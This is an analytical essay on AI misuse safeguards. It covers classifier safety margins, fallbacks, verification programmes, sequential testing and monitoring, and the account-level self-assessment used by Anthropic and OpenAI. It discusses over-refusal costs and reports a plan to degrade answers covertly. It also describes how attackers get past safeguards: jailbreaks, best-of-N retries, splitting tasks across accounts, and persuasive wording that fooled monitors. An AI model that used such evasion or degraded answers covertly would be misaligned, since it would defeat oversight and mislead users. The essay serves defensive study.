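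The cyber safeguards did well in tests before the launch. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. An external partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But a classifier that blocked every question about computers would also have passed all these tests, because they didn't measure false positives, which were the policy's drawback.

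### The safety margin as a cost-based threshold

Anthropic blocked many harmless requests on purpose. Its classifiers have a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that they block anyway, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

Such a margin makes sense if a miss is far more costly than a false positive, by the same rule as in the worked example. If *B* is the cost of refusing a benign exchange, *M* the cost of answering a harmful one and *p* the probability of harm after all the evidence, refusing has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)·*B* < *p·M*, or:

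*p* / (1 − *p*) > *B* / *M*

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the service should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above about 1%. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, the base rate in the worked example. The service should then refuse any exchange it knows nothing about and answer only when there is some evidence of innocence. Anthropic's treatment of biology at launch was close to this policy.

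A person asking about proteins can exceed the rule's threshold even if Anthropic thinks they are probably innocent. Someone with a 99.9% chance of being innocent has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, which is ten times a threshold of 0.01%. The rule depends on *M*, which nobody can measure well for something as rare as a biological attack. An operator who overestimates *M* tenfold will set the threshold ten times too low, and nearly all the people harmed by that mistake will be innocent.

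A low cut-off also makes jailbreaks harder. On the normal curves from the worked example, harmful answers score 4.37 on average. An attacker has to lower that average by 1.28 to reach a cut-off of 3.09, but by 2.17 to reach one of 2.20. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks work only partly, getting an attacker into the safety margin but not to the dangerous content behind it. A universal jailbreak would still get past both cut-offs.

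### What changes when a weaker model answers

Anthropic describes a fallback as "a far better experience" than a refusal. A false positive that triggers a fallback harms the user less, so the best threshold changes too.

Suppose that a benign user who gets the weaker model loses a fraction *d* of what a refusal would have cost. Suppose also that the weaker model gives a harmful user a fraction *w* of the dangerous help. The expected costs are:

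strong model: *p·M*

weaker model: *p·w·M* + (1 − *p*)·*d·B*

refusal: (1 − *p*)·*B*

The first two lines imply that the weaker model is better than the strong one when the odds of harm exceed (*B*/*M*) × *d*/(1 − *w*). The last two imply that refusal is better than the weaker model when the odds exceed (*B*/*M*) × (1 − *d*)/*w*. The weaker model is the best choice at some odds only if the first threshold is below the second, which simplifies to *d* + *w* < 1. A fallback is therefore useless if the weaker model frustrates honest users as much as a refusal would, or helps attackers as much as the strong model would.

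Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, *d* is 0.1, and *w* is 0.05. A service that can only refuse should refuse when the probability exceeds 0.1%. If it also has a weaker model, it should use that model from about 0.01% and refuse only above about 1.8%. The table applies these thresholds to the million exchanges and the output score from the worked example. Its total counts each wrong refusal as 1.

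| Response to a flag | Benign exchanges refused | Benign exchanges sent to the weaker model | Harmful exchanges answered by the strong model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3,340 | 0 | 4.9 | 8,200 |
| Weaker model | 0 | 14,000 | 1.5 | 7,800 |
| Weaker model, or refusal above 1.8% | 370 | 13,600 | 1.5 | 3,900 |

With a fallback to a weaker model, the service flags over four times as many harmless exchanges but still has a lower overall loss. A high fallback rate is therefore not as bad as an equally high refusal rate. Most of the improvement disappears if the service never refuses, because the weaker model then also answers the most obvious attacks. In practice, the weaker model can decline those attacks itself, which gives roughly the result in the third row without a separate cut-off for refusals.

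The value of *d* also varies widely between users. Someone who wants to know what a protein is loses almost nothing by getting an answer from Opus. A researcher who came to Fable with a problem that only Fable can solve loses nearly as much as if Fable had refused. If Anthropic used an average *d* to set the cut-off, it would underestimate the loss to the people most likely to trigger the cut-off.

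### Objections in the first days

The strongest early criticism concerned Anthropic's plan to degrade Fable's responses subtly and without notice when a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Understanding AI reports that critics feared it would undermine academic tests of the model and make any Anthropic release hard to trust. Late on 10 June, Anthropic replaced the hidden degradation with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that an earlier version had described the initial safeguards.

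Secrecy may keep attackers from learning what sets off a classifier, but it makes each false positive more harmful. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question or try another model, but a researcher who doesn't know about the switch may publish test results for answers that Anthropic deliberately made worse. That could do more damage than a refusal. If it does, *d* in the formula is above 1 and the fallback is never worth using.

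The visible fallbacks were unpopular too. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The announcement had promoted the model's abilities in drug discovery, so the people whose questions were rerouted included those it was most likely to attract.

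Anthropic replied that it knew the policy would frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good answer to the charge that biologists were worse off, since they would have been using an Opus model during the delay anyway. The reply is weaker on how long such a broad filter should stay, because after release the pressure to fix it comes mainly from the minority it affects.

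### Suspension and a stricter cyber classifier

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Biologists had already been getting weaker answers before the suspension because Anthropic did not know who was asking.

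The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day with a retrained cyber classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

According to Anthropic, the bypass was not very dangerous. It reached into the safety margin and gave access to routine defensive work, which several less capable models could also do. If so, the retraining prevented little direct harm, and *M* alone hardly justifies the additional false positives. The decision is easier to defend if the harm from a miss includes how others react to it. One report had just led to Fable being suspended for every customer for almost three weeks, so a second could have had very serious consequences even if it was technically minor.

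Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which amounts to a method for estimating *M*. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. If the gain over existing tools is zero, the other factors aren't scored. For example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. On this reasoning, the safety margin for an ability should shrink as other models acquire it.

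### Four kinds of cyber use

With Fable back in service, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers learn to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to "known good actors" |
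| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The categories already reflect a tradeoff between helping defenders and hindering attackers. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as ways to avoid detection by security software, but Anthropic prohibits these techniques because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do.

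In the high-risk category, Anthropic distinguishes legitimate from harmful work by who is doing it and under what authorisation. A conversation contains very little of this information, so a classifier that has only the conversation can recognise penetration testing but must apply the same decision to everyone who asks for it. If that decision is to block, a more accurate classifier would block more legitimate consultants, because it would miss fewer of their requests.

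Such blocks don't count as errors under Anthropic's categories, just as blocks on vaccine researchers didn't in OpenAI's biology test. If Fable refuses to debug a web page, that is a false positive, but if it refuses to help with the consultant's authorised test, the classifier is working as intended. A false-positive rate based on these categories would therefore leave out blocks on the consultant's work.

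Verifying identity, as OpenAI's programme does, could separate these users, but the evidence must be strong when the threshold is very low. In the invented example for OpenAI, 0.07% of requests from verified accounts were harmful. That is well below the rate for ordinary accounts, but still above the 0.01% at which the illustrative service switches to its weaker model.

### Moving the cut-off and improving the classifier

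On 7 August, Anthropic updated the biology safeguards. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People could now use Fable to interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical tasks.

An operator can reduce false positives by raising the cut-off, but this lets more harmful exchanges through. Improving the classifier can reduce false positives without that effect. The illustrative service with a fallback flagged 14,000 benign exchanges and missed 1.5% of harmful ones. The table shows two ways to cut its false positives by 85%.

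| Change | Benign exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,000 | 1.5 |
| Higher cut-off, same classifier | 2,100 | 6.6 |
| Better classifier, with average scores 5.03 apart instead of 4.37 | 2,100 | 1.5 |

A drop in false positives therefore can't show by itself whether the classifier got better. The number of misses has to be known too.

Anthropic retrained the classifier in August. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it generated new training data from these rules. Anthropic attributes the result to the retrained classifier being better at distinguishing benign from dual-use questions.

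The new rules also changed what the classifier was supposed to block, which neither change in the table does. At launch, Anthropic intended to block almost all biology, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would have turned away students. Some of the 85% comes from dropping that goal, which required no improvement in accuracy. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate before or after the update, so we can't tell how much of the 85% came from new rules, better detection or a more lenient boundary. The figure also covers all biology fallbacks, including any that were justified.

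The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* presents the update as a bet on the tension between access and catastrophe. That description fits a higher cut-off for blocking, which gives users more access but increases risk. But to the extent that the classifier learned to recognise harmless questions, users gained access without added risk.

For the launch, Anthropic also combined very broad rules with a low cut-off. During the suspension in June, it retrained the cyber classifier against a specific technique. The classifier got better at detecting that technique, but it also flagged more of programmers' harmless work, as it would have with a lower cut-off. Without error rates on a fixed set of other attacks, it is impossible to tell whether the classifier improved overall or only became stricter.

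After the August update, Fable still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Training the classifier better can't solve this, because these requests are dual use even when it classifies them correctly.

### What the Life Sciences Verification Program permits

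Anthropic had previously exempted some known users from its output classifiers' restrictions, as it explained in a May 2025 report. Staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and, to guard against stolen accounts, how well it protected its information.

When Anthropic launched Fable, it planned a similar programme for a small number of biology researchers, which would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. This split makes sense because a job at a medical institute makes a virology question less suspicious but doesn't explain a request for an exploit.

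Progress was slower for researchers than for the general public. On 27 August, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus models. It was working with the US government to set up an access programme for Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants.

The Life Sciences Verification Program now gives verified professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life sciences researchers to the programme for advanced capabilities. The programme addresses the gap that the August update left. A question about molecular design can be acceptable from a drug developer Anthropic has verified, but the public classifier still has to treat the same question as if anyone might have sent it. Verified researchers still face some limits, because the programme keeps safeguards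 that Anthropic describes as "refined".

Security professionals have a similar programme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access in October, each with less blocking than the public models, which continue to block most cyber work. A security team can apply for the level that suits its work. Both programmes require users to apply in advance. Wybitul proposed asking for context about the user only after the system detects that a question is in the grey zone. People who never ask such questions would not have to identify themselves, but a researcher who does would have to wait for verification in the middle of a task.

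Verifying who users are also doesn't establish what their work is for. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic found requests coming through a platform for life scientists, whose users included virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. They had tried to hide the purpose of their work. Many of them could presumably have passed a professional background check, and a single request can look legitimate even when it is part of a dangerous project. Because the requests came through the platform, verifying its operator would have revealed little about the people making them.

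## Evidence gathered across a conversation and an account

The virologists who hid the purpose of their work sent requests that could each pass as ordinary research. A service that keeps a record of such requests can compare them, and together they may reveal more than any one alone. But the record also includes every false alarm, so innocent users can come to look more suspicious over time too.

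### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone who misuses a service, and misusers make a certain kind of request twice as often as other users. One such request raises the probability that an account belongs to a misuser only from 0.01% to 0.02%. Ten independent requests of this kind multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, and raise the probability to about 9%.

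Requests from the same person are rarely independent. Someone who sends the same question ten times has given the service one piece of evidence, so the combined likelihood ratio is still 2. Related questions fall somewhere in between. If the scores follow normal curves and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, among misusers and benign users alike, ten equal scores that would each double the odds have a combined ratio of:

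combined ratio = 2^(10 / (1 + 9*ρ*))

| Correlation | Combined ratio | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 9.3% |
| 0.1 | 38 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% |

A correlation of just 0.1 removes most of the effect. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined ratio would stay below 4 even if the user sent a thousand such requests.

When a user repeats a question, its topic should count as evidence only once, but the repetition can be evidence too. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker resubmits a prompt with small changes, often hundreds of times, until a version succeeds. Few honest users ask a question in 300 slightly different ways, so the retrying itself has a high likelihood ratio.

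### How false alarms add up

Now suppose that a classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange, about the same as the refusal rate of Anthropic's production cascade. If its errors are independent, the chance that a benign user gets at least one flag in 1,000 exchanges is:

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.39

A service that closed accounts after a single flag would lose 39% of the honest users who stayed that long. After 10,000 exchanges, which a programmer using an AI agent can reach quickly, it would lose over 99%.

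The operator could raise the classifier's threshold for flagging. To keep the chance of any false alarm over 1,000 exchanges at 1%, the false-alarm rate per exchange would have to fall to about 0.001%. On the normal curves from the worked example, this would lower recall from 86% to 54%.

In practice, some users get many more false alarms than others. The average user in this example gets half a false flag per 1,000 exchanges. If all the false flags fall on one user in twenty, those users get ten each and everyone else gets none. Fewer people are affected, but their records look far worse. Requiring several flags before acting protects people who are flagged once by chance, but it does little for people whose work repeatedly sets off the classifier.

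### Deciding when the evidence is enough

Sequential testing is the statistical method for this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War for inspecting goods, so that inspectors could stop as soon as the evidence was clear instead of always testing a fixed number of items. After each observation, the test multiplies the running likelihood ratio by the new one. It stops with an alarm if the result rises above an upper limit and with an all-clear if it falls below a lower one:

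upper limit ≈ (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate

lower limit ≈ miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

For a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the limits are about 900 and 0.1. The output classifier in the worked example gave the same ratios for a flag and for the absence of one, but here the error rates apply to the whole series of observations instead of a single exchange. It would take ten independent requests, each with a ratio of 2, to cross the upper limit.

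An AI service can't permanently clear a user, since the user may start misusing the service tomorrow, but it can drop the lower limit and keep only the upper one. Among benign users, the running ratio averages 1 at every point, because the ratios that rise by chance balance the ones that fall. With an upper limit of 1,000, at most one benign user in 1,000 will therefore ever trigger a false alarm, however long the service monitors them.

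Different responses can have different limits. The table again assumes that one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser.

| Combined ratio | Benign users who ever reach it | Probability of misuse at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | At most 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | At most 0.1% | 9% |
| 100,000 | At most 0.001% | 91% |

A ratio of 100 might justify an automated second check and 1,000 a human review, while closing an account should probably require about 100,000. The bound holds only if each new ratio takes the earlier exchanges into account. If a service treats ten related questions as independent, its calculated ratio can reach 1,000 when the true ratio is 4.

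Good behaviour lowers the ratio, which helps anyone who later steals the account. Suppose an ordinary request has a likelihood ratio of 0.95. After 200 of them, a thief can send 24 requests with a ratio of 2 before the 25th reaches the limit of 1,000. On a new account, the tenth would reach it. Attackers can also pad their own accounts with harmless questions. The cumulative-sum test, a variant designed to detect a change in behaviour, resets the running ratio to 1 whenever it would fall lower, so the owner's record doesn't help the thief. But its guarantee is weaker, because every benign user will eventually cross the limit. A limit of 1,000 guarantees only that false alarms are at least 1,000 exchanges apart on average, so the operator has to set it much higher.

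### Safety summaries in ChatGPT

A running number is easy to store, but it doesn't preserve what the user wrote. OpenAI's system for combining signals across ChatGPT conversations instead keeps short notes, which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls *safety summaries*. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, where a request that seems ordinary may mean something different after earlier signs of distress or violent intent.

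A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which are meant to record only facts relevant to safety. ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern, and OpenAI distinguishes them from the memory that personalises ChatGPT's answers. When a note applies, ChatGPT may calm the conversation, withhold details or point the user towards help. OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note and how long the model should consider it.

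If someone has mentioned the same fear in twenty conversations, a one-sentence note can record it without counting it twenty times, as adding up scores would. Evidence of distress is also less likely to be staged, because a person in distress usually has no reason to learn which words trigger a classifier. A false positive does less harm when it leads to a gentler answer instead of a closed account, so the threshold can be lower than for a ban for cyber misuse.

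OpenAI tested how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult simulated cases:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the table doesn't show how many failures remain. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The improvement in the first row also reflects new training on how to read a single conversation, so it can't be attributed to the summaries alone.

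In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note, such as one that records a novelist's murder plot as violent thoughts, can affect later conversations. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. That is reassuring for most people, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT becomes too cautious with novelists or crime researchers.

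OpenAI may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. The evidence would be harder to interpret there, because attackers would have a reason to keep anything worth noting out of their conversations.

### The allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Collecting evidence helps only if the service acts on it, and a pending lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to act. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems were scoring his messages for self-harm during that time. According to the complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, the systems flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%.

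Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for Raine's parents, alleges that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline. It alleges that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the parents' claim that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations with the technology it used to block requests for copyrighted material.

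OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Both accounts could be accurate on this point, because ChatGPT could have recommended help many times and also continued conversations that the parents believe it should have ended.

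If the alleged scores are right, a review could have started without a better way of combining them, because one message scoring over 90% would have been enough and there were allegedly 23. Such a score is probably the likelihood that the message contains self-harm content, not that the writer is in immediate danger. Many people discuss suicidal thoughts without being about to act on them. The alleged rise over three months could have helped distinguish them from people in immediate danger, but a classifier that reads one message at a time cannot detect a rise.

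Long conversations can also make the model's own safeguards less reliable, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2025, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) compared adversarial conversations of 11 and 101 turns and found that safety fell to as low as 15% in the longer ones. The paper suggests that a partial concession stays in the conversation history and may encourage the model to keep conceding.

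### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic's self-assessment selects conversations for human review. It covers the whole conversation so far, so a later message can change the meaning of an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues also have Claude record whether it refused and give a one-sentence reason.

An example from Anthropic's announcement, retold by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), shows why later turns matter. A user mentions a company security exercise and asks for a script that encrypts a folder. The user then asks for the script to delete the original files, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers. Claude writes all of it. The assessment labels the conversation as ransomware, records that Claude did not refuse and gives the conversation the highest priority, 10. In another example, Claude refuses, but the conversation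 still gets a priority of 5.

As noted earlier, the method's recall for Claude Fable 5 was 78% (94% for high-priority conversations), and its false-positive rate was 1%. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, then out of a million the method would flag 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 benign ones, so about 7% of its flags would be correct. If Anthropic blocked on these flags, it would interrupt almost 13 harmless conversations for each harmful one it stopped.

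The same flags are useful for review because they reduce a million conversations to fewer than 11,000, and the priority scores determine which of those to read first. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's post, reports that the system also groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team.

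Grouping flags can make them much more reliable. Suppose each account has 20 conversations a day, and one account in 1,000 belongs to a misuser, with five harmful conversations among its 20. If the safety team reviews every account with at least three flags, it will find about 93% of the misusers and review only 0.1% of the benign accounts. Nearly half of the accounts it reviews will belong to misusers, compared with 7% of single flags.

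Now suppose that one account in 200 belongs to a security professional, and that a fifth of these professionals' harmless conversations trigger a flag. Each day, about 79% of them would reach three flags, and the share of misusers among the reviewed accounts would fall to about 16%. The number of flags also has to be compared with the account's traffic, because a business with a million benign conversations a day would get about 10,000 false flags.

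Anthropic also tested self-assessment for real-time blocking, where it reduced the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%. According to the Chinese summary, an attacker who gets blocked learns which message triggered the system and can keep rewording it. Delayed review doesn't give the attacker this feedback, but the attacker still receives the answer, so the method protects mainly against continued misuse and does little about a single dangerous reply.

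It has found misuse on a scale that is hard to explain as chance. In one investigation, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic gave evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, it led to a group using Claude Code to automate romance scams.

Because the assessments are secret, however, innocent users can't correct a mistaken one before a reviewer reads the conversation. Many users objected when Anthropic announced the method, and some accused Claude of informing on them.

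### What a model may miss about itself

A model that assesses its own conversation has the full context and needs little extra compute, less than 2% in Anthropic's measurements. But O’Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a jailbreak that persuaded the model during the conversation may persuade it again during the review. A separate moderation model may be weaker, but the jailbreak hasn't already worked on it.

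This doesn't always happen. In the ransomware example, Claude wrote the script and then gave the conversation its highest priority. One possible explanation is what *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* calls a lack of "metacognitive coherence", where a model answers a request that it would classify as harmful if asked. Writing a reply and judging it are different tasks, so a direct question can bring out knowledge that the model didn't use when replying. The essay also argues that misuse detection is a capability that should improve as models do. Anthropic's results support this, since recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four model sizes to 96% for the largest.

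The remaining misses may still overlap with the model's other failures. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested three small open models with a monitor that reads their internal activations. For the three models respectively, 366, 411 and 568 harmful requests reworded to be persuasive got an answer and passed both the monitor and a separate guard, Llama Guard 3. Neither check was a model's written review of its own answer, so this isn't a direct test of self-assessment, but it shows that persuasive wording can get past the model and two different checks at once. The separate guard's failures also suggest that independence from the main model isn't enough if the same wording gets past both.

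Self-assessment's average recall could hide such an overlap. Claude presumably finds it easier to flag a conversation in which it has already refused, because it has already recognised the harm. Suppose it refused in half of the harmful conversations in a test and flagged 95% of those. An overall recall of 78% would then mean it flagged only 61% of the harmful requests it had answered, which matter most. Reporting recall separately for answered requests would show the size of the difference.

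Training may also pass on a stronger model's blind spots, teaching Claude to treat as harmless whatever that model considers harmless. Anthropic first trained Claude on assessments written by the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it for, among other things, giving priorities close to that model's. Claude did learn more than the stronger model's categories, however. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell.

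A service can limit the damage from a shared blind spot by keeping at least one check that works differently from the others. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed rules that the model can't override. For ransomware, such a rule might stop an agent from encrypting files outside its project folder, whatever reason the user gives.

### Misuse that spans many requests

These methods need a record of past interactions, but many business customers had *zero data retention* contracts, under which Anthropic checked each request and then discarded it. Starting with Fable 5, Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models and began keeping data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a system that analyses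 and deletes each interaction separately will miss it.

One operation from Anthropic's September threat report fits this description. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The attackers did not use the Fable or Mythos-class models that led to the new policy. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), only one case in the report involved those models, and it was a case of distillation. The argument for keeping data on them therefore relies on what attackers did with weaker models.

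Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the retention, often because regulations limit who may hold their data. Anthropic's compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which has been in public beta since November 2026. The customer stores the prompts and responses in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Automated systems analyse a moving window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses, and no one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

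The customer's own staff also have better evidence about a request than Anthropic does. A bank can check within minutes whether it hired the consultant who is scanning its network and whether the test is approved, which no classifier could establish from the conversation. Staff should therefore be able to clear false positives faster. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, and a company with too few analysts may leave alerts unread.

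The arrangement is suited to detecting threats to the customer, including stolen accounts, dishonest employees and agents that exceed their instructions. It is much weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the alert then goes to the people responsible. An attacker who spreads the work over accounts at several companies may also be harder to find when each company's records are stored in a separate cloud.

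The length of the window also limits detection. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic argues for keeping data for a "meaningful period" but doesn't explain why that period should be 30 days. Someone who sends one part of a project every six weeks would never have two parts in the same 30-day window. A longer window would catch slower attackers, but the customer would have to store more sensitive data, and benign users would have more time to trigger false alarms.

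### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

Storing the requests together isn't enough if the system still scores them one by one. Suppose an attacker splits a project into 20 questions, each 1.2 times as common among attackers as among other users. Even if the questions are independent, their combined ratio is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, far below a limit of 1,000. If the attacker spreads them evenly over four accounts, the ratio for each account is about 2.5.

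The parts may be much stronger evidence when one system reads them together. The correct calculation judges each part in the light of the earlier ones:

ln LR(all parts) = ln LR(part 1) + ln LR(part 2, given part 1) + …

A question about how to delete system logs has a low likelihood ratio by itself because administrators often ask it. The same question may have a ratio of 50 if the user has already asked how to get into a particular company's network and copy its customer files. Earlier requests help explain a later one, just as the request helps an exchange classifier recognize a disguised answer.

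A monitor can't easily read a month of an organisation's traffic at once. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes one solution, which Anthropic developed for models that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then a model summarises those summaries, so that a reviewer can recognise a pattern across many small steps. A thousand similar accounts created in one night reveal a great deal about purpose, almost none of which is evident from a single click or completed form.

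Summaries can also lose the evidence. The first model has to select what to keep before anyone knows which detail will matter, and the attacker has chosen parts that look unimportant. A summary such as "the user asked about log management" would omit what links the question to the break-in. Sumers and colleagues describe their method as early research with room to improve.

To test such a monitor properly, a team would give it attacks split into parts and hidden among ordinary work, along with equally long records from security professionals and biologists. The team would measure how many parts the attacker completes before the alarm, because an alarm after the last part comes too late to prevent the harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* calls for much more thorough study of monitoring systems, but its researchers had no access to the systems leading AI companies use.
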